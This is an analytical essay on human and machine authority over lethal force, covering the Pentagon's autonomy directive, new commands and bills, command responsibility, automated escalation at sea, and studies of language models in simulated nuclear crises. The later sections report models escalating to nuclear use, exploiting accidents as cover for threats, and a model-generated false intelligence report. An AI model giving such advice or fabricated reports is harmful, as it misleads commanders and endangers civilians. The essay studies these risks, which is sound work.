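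CSIS criticises the Pentagon for starting with grand concepts and then spending years pushing them down to users. It contrasts this with Delta, which met soldiers' needs before giving generals a view of the whole force. The criticism is fair, but Mission Control shows that a system's origin does not determine how an army will use it.

American writers on the subject generally want AI to support initiative. Ropelewski warns that relying too much on AI recommendations could weaken it, and calls for better training and for keeping human judgement at the centre of critical decisions. Jensen and Kwon also say that AI will not replace mission command, but they describe its orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution", the loose version that fits almost any army. If a major general on the Army staff and a leading scholar define mission command this way, the Army could centralise most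 of its planning and still believe it was practising it.

The Army could check whether authority has shifted by counting who approves fire missions before and after a division receives the new software. If battalions approved 80% of their own missions before and 40% a year later, authority would have moved to higher headquarters, regardless of written doctrine. The comparison would have to involve similar missions, since a division may have good reason to control its scarce long-range rockets more closely than a battalion's mortars.

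### When each pressure prevails

The length of the engagement and the quality of the communications link determine who can decide. If headquarters needs four minutes to decide and send an order, and a leader at the front needs one minute, then only the leader at the front can decide in time during a three-minute engagement.

| Time before the target is gone | Link to headquarters works | Link to headquarters is cut |
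|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Headquarters or the local leader | The local leader |
| 2 minutes | The local leader | The local leader |
| 5 seconds | A machine, within limits set earlier | A machine, within limits set earlier |

A commander has a real choice only in the first row, while the link works. Better software can extend this choice to more decisions. If headquarters needed only 90 seconds, for example, it could also make the two-minute decisions. Better jamming reduces the choice again by disrupting the link.

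When either headquarters or a junior leader could make the decision, political sensitivity favours headquarters. A strike near a border, an embassy or a neutral ship can have consequences that a lieutenant cannot judge, and a government may prefer to lose the target rather than let the lieutenant decide. The government can require approval even for a two-minute engagement, although this often rules out the attack in practice. Approval from above adds little when the target is an ordinary truck in a long war, and the delay may let hundreds of trucks escape.

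Trust in subordinates matters most when the stakes are moderate and either level could decide. Ukrainian commanders delegate partly because they have watched their crews work, whereas a commander who doubts the crews will use a good communications link to direct them. Directing them can be reasonable on any one day, but if headquarters takes every ten-minute decision for years because the link allows it, junior leaders will have had little practice when jamming leaves them to decide alone.

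A commander can avoid this by leaving some decisions to subordinates even when the link is good. If a brigade commander watches the video while a lieutenant decides what to do about the truck, and they discuss the choice afterwards, the lieutenant gets practice and the commander learns how far to trust that lieutenant when the link fails.

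## The rules and organisations armed forces are rewriting

A machine's authority to choose targets depends on written rules, many of which officials are rewriting, whereas a brigade commander can change how much to leave to a lieutenant from one day to the next. Some of the documents involved are more binding than others. A Pentagon directive binds the whole department, while a doctrine manual guides officers in planning and fighting but leaves them room to depart from it. The US Army's main operations manual, FM 3-0, reissued in March 2025, is doctrine, so it cannot be used to approve a weapon that a directive requires senior officials to review. A plan commits an organisation to dates, and a bill has no legal force until it becomes law.

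### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public edition took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 edition. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

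The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up the ambiguity when it rewrote the directive.

People can exercise this judgement long before a weapon fires. A captain who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic has judged that anything fast, low and heading for the ship is probably a missile. In the earlier example, the staff who wrote the drone boats' settings judged which ships the boats could attack, where and for how long. Nobody has to approve each engagement. Shortly before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the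 loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text doesn't include it either.

The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it even sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved, but officials sometimes describe it as if it did require one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official in June 2026 who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be a fair description of how American forces work today. If so, the practice rests on custom and could change without anyone rewriting the directive.

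The detailed requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information, because he or she did not expect them to fire.

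The department also accepts some risk. It wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure for them. Its definition of minimising failures expressly rules out meeting that goal by never firing.

The 2023 edition drops the 2012 ban on semi-autonomous weapons choosing new targets after losing contact, and merely lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. The practical difference may be small, since a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval.

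### The review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second most senior officer) must all approve it. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as one of the three approvers.

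At the first review, reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second, they want these things demonstrated. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. If they had approved the drone boats for a strait without ferries, sending them to a busy harbour would probably require another review. Software changes are harder to judge because a developer may retrain an image-recognition model every few weeks, and each version will behave slightly differently. A working group can advise on whether a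 change needs review, but only if a service or agency asks.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks, and non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act only on equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed. The directive doesn't apply to some other things, including cyber weapons and mines. The rules apply to the weapons and software described earlier roughly as follows.

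| Weapon or software | Treatment under the directive | Two senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing automatically to protect its own ship | Supervised local defence | No |
| Drone that finishes its dive on a tank the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone boats that search a strait for landing ships | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat, firing at drones that approach it | Defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
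| CAPTOR mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Software agent that attacks a computer network | Outside the directive | No |
| Maven recommending targets to a person | Outside the directive, unless it counts as part of a weapon | No |

The senior review therefore applies mainly to weapons that search for targets, while missile defence and cyber operations, the two kinds of fighting in which orders are most often too late, are exempt. Exempting missile defence is reasonable, given the advantages of ship defence described earlier. The case for exempting cyber weapons is less obvious, because an agent loose in a network may be as hard for its supervisor to reach as any drone. This directive does not cover cyber weapons, though the Pentagon may have other rules for them.

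Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Either the exemptions covered every weapon the services wanted, or the prospect of the review discouraged them from proposing others. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, so in a war one signature could replace the six that the review requires.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

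In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not published a revised edition by early December. One may be circulating inside the department, but its contents are not yet public, and the 2023 edition is still the best guide to American policy.

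According to the memorandum, the updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI systems in general must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed". This definition has no time limit, so a supervisor who could stop a salvo in progress would meet it, and perhaps so would one who could only change the settings before the next salvo. For weapons that finish an engagement in seconds, the revised directive would have to specify which is enough.

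Under the memorandum, commanders remain accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken strikes.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. This follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about using the company's models in fully autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). If suppliers can no longer insist on their own limits, the directive's requirements matter more.

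Reactions to the planned update have been divided. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would manage the risks if a new edition sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. Both positions are sensible, because the memorandum orders an update without specifying its contents.

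Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. If so, even yearly reviews may be too slow, but they could also change requirements too often for weapons developers. A drone that passes its first review in 2027 and is ready for service in 2030 might have to meet a standard that officials have revised three times since its design was settled.

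### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Two proposals for the new edition concern what the directive should cover. Bondar and Mande, writing for the think tank CSIS, want an autonomous weapon system to mean any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that the present definition already depends on what a system does, but that officials read it as applying only to munitions.

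Suppose ten simple drones can each fly to a set of coordinates and detonate, but none of them selects a target. A program at headquarters finds vehicles in video from other drones, selects which to hit and sends out the coordinates without human approval. Each drone on its own is an ordinary guided weapon. A developer might argue that the program isn't a weapon and so needs no review, even though it selects the targets. Under CSIS's definition, it would need review.

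The Pentagon could perhaps close this gap without a new definition. Its dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system, and that equipment can reasonably include the computer that picks the targets. This reading is easiest to apply when one program serves one weapon, and much harder when hundreds of kinds of drone take tasks from the same software, as in Ukraine.

CSIS's explanation is also broader than its definition, covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Maven's recommendations can lead to a kill even though a person chooses the target, and so can a program that decides which battery gets shells. If every update to these systems needed the signatures of three senior officials, waiting for them would slow the experiments with autonomy that CSIS wants the United States to start now. The narrower definition, which covers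 only software that acts without a person, is more workable.

In July 2026 Noah Tan argued more modestly in Just Security that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. He wasn't responding directly to CSIS, and he agrees that the Pentagon should settle where AI that plans and directs attacks belongs. His main concern is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon.

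The directive answers part of this, since a particular formation of tanks qualifies and "any tank of this model" does not. But Tan describes a swarm launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one at a time, or whether that would mean choosing targets no operator selected.

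Delay quickly makes this worse. A tank moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 2.5 km after five minutes, an area of about 20 sq km. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 km, or about 314 sq km. A swarm that arrives after 20 minutes instead of five has to search 16 times as much ground, which may hold other vehicles that look like the target tanks. The same weapon under the same order becomes more autonomous in practice the longer it takes to arrive. The revised directive could deal with this by making the operator's selection expire after a set time or distance, much as the jammed drone boats' authority did.

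Tan also shows that a weapon's category can depend on how a force uses it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final call on each target. New orders could remove that step without any change to the drone. Under the 2023 directive, commanders in the field may not use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. On paper, the same senior officials would therefore have to approve the change, but a unit under attack might not wait for them.

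### Targeting doctrine

The most important recent change in American doctrine is a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which guides all the services in choosing and attacking targets. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026, but only the 2018 edition is public. Bloomberg saw internal documents about the new edition and reported on them in June, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The new edition reportedly foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

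*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a summary of the Bloomberg story by the company SoftwareSeni, concludes that people will stop initiating strikes and instead monitor those that AI initiates, with perhaps only seconds to veto them. This infers a lot from one reported sentence. A manual can cover such systems in advance without authorising any, and a weapon that searched for its own targets would still need its two approvals under Directive 3000.09. "Initiates actions" could also mean something as minor as sending a drone to take a closer look.

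The sentence could still matter because officers plan and train from doctrine. If the manual describes the human role as monitoring, staffs will design their procedures and screens for a person who monitors. By the time a weapon reaches senior officials for review, units may already have stopped practising any other role. Public manuals are more limited. They let crews leave air defence systems on automatic, but their passages on initiative concern human subordinates.

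### Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest planned change is a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), under an officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Hegseth presented it mainly as a way to fix a purchasing system that could not keep up with technology.

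It follows two smaller steps. In April he told Congress to expect a lower-ranking command for autonomous warfare. In July he ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). Proposed funding has also grown. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started with $225 million in late 2025, and that the 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for it, 240 times as much.

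Under a one-page Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials are to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs operations, needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary would delegate existing powers under the memo's proposal. The command could therefore start work without a new law, though probably in a weaker form.

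According to the memo, the command's mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This describes an organisation that supplies forces, but does not specify who may order those forces to attack or who decides what they may do when they lose contact.

Suppose AutoWarCom sends 5,000 drones to the Pacific. If it only buys the drones and trains their crews, the commander in the Pacific decides when to use them. If it also directs operations, two four-star officers could have forces in the same strait under different rules. AutoWarCom could influence engagements even if it only supplies the drones. If it ships them with software that treats 95% confidence as enough to attack, a busy staff in the Pacific may never change the setting. An office in the United States would then in effect have made one of the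 main decisions, even though the regional commander holds the authority to engage.

The Senate's version is clearer on this point. In its draft defence bill, the Armed Services Committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command that would train forces and write doctrine but use those forces in operations "through other combatant commands", Liang reports. Regional commanders would then keep the authority to engage.

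### Bills in Congress

The committee finished work on that bill, the annual defence authorisation for 2027, on 10 June 2026. The bill would write the two-stage review into law, so that a defence secretary could not abolish it by issuing a new directive. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses.

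The intervention requirement changes little for missile defence, because the crew can already switch the system off. Its effect on weapons that lose contact depends on how lawyers read it. A jammed drone boat breaks the law if operators must be able to intervene throughout the mission, but complies if it only has to stop by itself when its authority runs out. The requirements Liang lists do not include a minimum time for a person to decide, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted.

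The additional testing also requires more testers. The bill gives much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban separately.

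Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wrote one of several other bills on the subject. The committee included substantial parts of it in the defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. "Ultimate human responsibility" establishes who answers for an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at the target, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that a machine chose two days after launch. A further provision, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills, which could provide evidence missing from the debate over lost practice.

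None of this was law when Liang's article appeared in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*. The House committee had approved a shorter version that required the Pentagon to update its own directive and left it to decide most of the details. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and Liang called the path of the Senate's provisions uncertain. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law that makes people central to decisions about force. A law is harder to change than a directive, which helps if the rule is right but could keep the rule in force after technology has overtaken it.

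### What American allies require

Allied governments use similar phrases, but the differences in wording matter for a weapon that acts before anyone can reach it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, compares the phrases.

| Country or alliance | Wording on human involvement | Could limits set in advance satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes |
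| United Kingdom, JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Perhaps |
| NATO, AI principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Probably |
| Australia, defence AI policy (2026) | Lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Not settled |

The last column is an interpretation that depends on the word "oversight". People can exercise judgement before an engagement, but "oversight" suggests that someone is watching while it happens. If a British drone boat lost its link and then attacked, people would have exercised plenty of judgement beforehand but would have no oversight of the attack. British policy also refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", which may be flexible enough to allow such an attack. The word "appropriate" gives American policy much the same flexibility.

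The Cove calls the three allied formulas siblings because they are based on the same law of war, though they differ in procedure, training and records. It complains that Australia has not chosen a formula in its published doctrine, so Australian officers in a coalition tend to work to whatever standard a partner has built into its software.

In the site's scenario, a partner's AI model produces a strike recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, and nobody has a prepared answer.

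The Cove suggests procedures that units could try before such a night. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would approve strikes above a certain risk level. The legal officer would run through five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Thirty seconds for five questions allows six seconds each, which is enough to read out a prepared answer but not to find one, so the staff would have to do most of the checking before the recommendation reached the commander. On a ship with 15 seconds left, even reading out the answers would take too long.

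The Cove also recommends that lawyers review decision-support software again when its developer retrains or replaces the model. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it is unsettled whether a new version of software that only advises people should trigger another review.

Governments have not agreed on common wording at the United Nations either. An expert group has met there for about a decade, and the UN had hoped to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. By July of that year the group had not produced one, according to Just Security, or agreed on a definition, according to Responsible Statecraft. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control".

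### Responsibility for a decision made in advance

All these formulas assume that someone answers for the result. American commanders remain responsible for what they delegate, but they are legally guilty in fewer cases. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and punish war crimes by their subordinates. Commanders who did not take feasible steps to stop a war crime can be responsible if they knew, or should have concluded from information they had, that a subordinate was committing it or about to commit it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the principle of command responsibility.

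This rule is hard to apply to machines because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a drone boat cannot intend anything. When the boats attacked the ferry carrying 400 passengers in the earlier example, no subordinate was guilty of a crime. A court would have to judge the commander's own conduct by considering what the commander knew when approving the settings and whether a reasonable commander would have taken further precautions.

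SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, says the main difficulty with autonomous weapons is whether their users can reasonably foresee and control the effects. This was easier in the past because, as Sari observes, armed forces used such weapons mostly against targets like missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. It is harder in a strait with 300 civilian ships passing through. The commander did not have to foresee that particular ferry, but probably should have foreseen that some civilian ship would look like a landing ship.

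Responsibility also continues after launch while the commander can still act. Suppose the harbour office had told headquarters at 08:00 that a ferry was leaving, and the boats attacked it at 09:30. The link was working, so the staff had 90 minutes to change the settings. A commander who received the message and ignored it would be in a much worse position than one who was never told. If the message reached only a junior officer, investigators would have to ask why it went no further. They might never find out without a record of the settings, the sensor data and who knew what. The Senate's requirement to log targeting data would supply part of that record.

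Many mistakes will still leave nobody guilty. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, and a commander who approved sensible settings on good information may have done everything the law requires even though the ferry is lost. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack when no individual is, but that gives the victims a different sort of justice. Armed forces can also discipline or dismiss an officer without proving a crime, and this may affect how carefully staffs write their settings more than the remote chance of a trial does.

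Losing the link does not settle whether the commander is responsible. Nobody could recall the boats after 13:30, so the commander could not feasibly have stopped the attack on the landing ship that came for the wounded at 15:00. But the commander had chosen a setting that allowed the boats to keep attacking for two hours without contact. If the commander knew on Tuesday that a ceasefire was close, a court could judge the commander on that choice instead.

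## Escalation between automated forces and ways to stop it

The drone boats in the strait fired on ships that people commanded. If the enemy's vessels also fired by themselves, each side's software would react to the other's, and the two might trade several attacks before anyone understood the first. Military writers distinguish accidental escalation, which results from an unintended event such as a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately but doesn't realise how the other side will take it. Automated forces could go from an accident to inadvertent escalation within a minute.

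### Two minutes at sea

Suppose two rival countries, North and South, keep uncrewed boats about 12 km apart in a disputed sea, each under rules its government considers defensive. Northern boats may shoot at incoming missiles without human approval, and if one of them is sunk, the others may fire on any southern boat in range. Southern boats may fire on any vessel that destroys a southern drone or boat.

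| Time | Event at sea | What headquarters learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A northern boat's radar mistakes an echo from the waves for a missile 30 seconds away | Nothing |
| 0:10 | The boat fires an interceptor and sends an automatic report | Nobody has read the report yet |
| 0:25 | The interceptor finds no missile, homes in on a southern surveillance drone and destroys it | South loses the drone's video but doesn't know why |
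| 0:35 | A southern boat fires four missiles at the northern boat | Nothing |
| 1:00 | The four missiles are still in flight | A northern officer reads that a boat has fired at a southern missile |
| 1:10 | The missiles are five seconds from impact | A southern officer reads that North has shot down a drone |
| 1:15 | Two of the missiles get through and sink the northern boat | North loses the boat's signal |
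| 1:25 | Other northern boats fire eight missiles | Both officers are still calling their superiors |
| 2:05 | The missiles sink three southern boats and hit a crewed supply ship beside them | South learns that sailors are dead |

Each headquarters learns of the exchange only after its own side has fired. The northern officer could still prevent the eight missiles, but the message describes a successful defence against a southern attack, so there seems to be no reason to intervene. The southern officer reads about an unprovoked shot. Only the northern boat's radar recording could show that there never was a missile. The recording may have sunk with the boat, and even if a copy exists, engineers might need hours to interpret it.

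Apart from the false echo and the stray interceptor, every machine did what its government had approved. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war, could also create such an echo deliberately. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists electronic warfare and inputs designed to fool a model among the ways an opponent can exploit reliance on autonomy.

Whether the exchange dies out depends on how many weapons each attack provokes. If every missile provokes two more, the eight missiles lead to 16, then 32, and after six rounds 512, by which time the boats would have run out of missiles. If every two missiles provoke only one, the eight lead to four, then two, then one, and the exchange ends after 15 missiles in total.

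The most dangerous rule here is the one that lets South's boats attack the vessel that fired. Phalanx, by contrast, fires only at the incoming weapon. If both sides had limited their boats to that kind of defence, the exchange would have ended after 25 seconds with the loss of one drone.

A false report can also start a crisis at human speed. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the US military prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). CNN's original story cited four sources familiar with the episode, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The report led to an operational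 plan even though people were involved throughout. But planning to board a ship takes much longer than 25 seconds, and the interception did not go ahead.

### What the flash crash does and does not explain

Writers often compare escalation between automated forces with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical similar incident with missiles instead of shares, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of "flash wars".

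In the crash, a large investor's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour.

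In war, too, programs that are each reasonable alone can drive one another to a result that none of their owners wanted, and a very short pause can break the cycle.

But the pause worked because buyers and sellers traded through an exchange that could stop them all at once. North and South have no such exchange, so if North's boats pause alone, South's can keep firing. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, who slow the fall, but no comparable force calms a fight once a ship is burning. And the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, while the deaths on the supply ship can't be reversed.

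Pauses can even make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its whole stock market after a steep fall, but suspended the rule within a week because investors had rushed to sell before the halt. A force that expects to lose its permission to fire might similarly rush to fire before a pause begins.

### Evidence from wargames

The research institute RAND ran a wargame that closely resembled the example at sea. It was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, recalls that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The designers had wondered whether anyone would care if robots destroyed each other, but the first human deaths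 changed the mood of the game.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND's report on the game, adds that players changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to show resolve. This is worrying because it loosens control when a mistake would do the most harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme, speculative scenario in which leaders show toughness by programming stricter responses into their drones, until one border violation sets off a chain of retaliation that ends in global war.

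RAND called its study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. People also decide how the machines behave in a tabletop game, so these games are better evidence of how officials react to fast weapons than of what the weapons would do. The same is true of a 2025 game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, in which an automated defensive system helped push a crisis over Taiwan out of control. Keating (2026), who took part, reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the story came from the game's script.

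### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These studies examine the advice a model might give a headquarters over days rather than software that fires within seconds, but they are relevant because an officer who has just lost a boat may ask a model what to do next.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five AI models run simulations in which eight countries chose from 27 actions each day for two weeks. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The worst escalation came from the only model not trained on human feedback. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

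Users can change this behaviour quite easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Instead telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

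The researchers ran each version only ten times. At the original rate of 0.08 nuclear actions per country, eight countries would produce about six nuclear actions across ten runs. The fall to none is therefore encouraging, but ten runs could miss a smaller risk. The researchers also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. A headquarters that found its model too cautious could remove the instruction as easily as the researchers had added it.

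A model's behaviour can also change during a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations with three models, in which the average civilian harm the models would accept from a strike rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. One model chose nearly four times as many civilian targets as another.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

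Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The opposing side could not tell them from deliberate attacks, much like the southern officer reading about the lost drone. The side that had the accident sometimes tried to exploit it, such as by using its new reputation for recklessness as cover for a deliberate threat. Twice, an accident turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choice into all-out nuclear war.

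GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may partly explain the difference. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions to the other side. King's College London, where Payne works, says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

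*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable AI models' answers can be. It put many variations of 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, though use stayed below 2%. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asks only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

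The answers also depend on details that should matter less. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of the gap may reflect the countries' real policies. Some models in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. They were deciding the last round of a fictional crisis in which only their own side had nuclear weapons.

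Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. Other analysts attribute escalation to training texts that contain much more about coercion than about compromise. League and Dawson ran only a few games and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

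If they are right about goals, the wording of a commander's intent matters a great deal, because an order such as "stop the enemy landing force" is also an instruction to win.

These studies don't show how likely AI is to escalate a real war. Researchers choose the crises, the models and the available actions, and offering several nuclear options makes a nuclear answer easier to choose. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because some models refused to answer otherwise, so their answers may not match what they would advise in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that we can learn little from games between models about a nuclear conflict in which people make the decisions. Still, the studies give good reason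 not to rely on a single answer from an untested model.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have faced the problem of late orders for longer than any other forces, and with the highest stakes. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. This prevented the Soviet Union from disarming the United States by destroying Washington. But a commander might then have to judge, perhaps with a broken radio, whether the president was dead or only out of contact.

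A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, an option called launch under attack, may have ten minutes or less to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, confirming the warning and gathering advisers use up much of that time. Planners write the options years in advance, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Submarines ease the pressure because a country that can still retaliate after an attack can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

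The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case its leaders could not respond to a nuclear attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts say that if it detected an attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. War on the Rocks describes its purpose as guaranteed retaliation, which could reduce the pressure on leaders to launch at the first warning. But Perimeter treated silence from headquarters as part of the evidence for an attack, so a communications failure during a crisis would have removed one of its safeguards.

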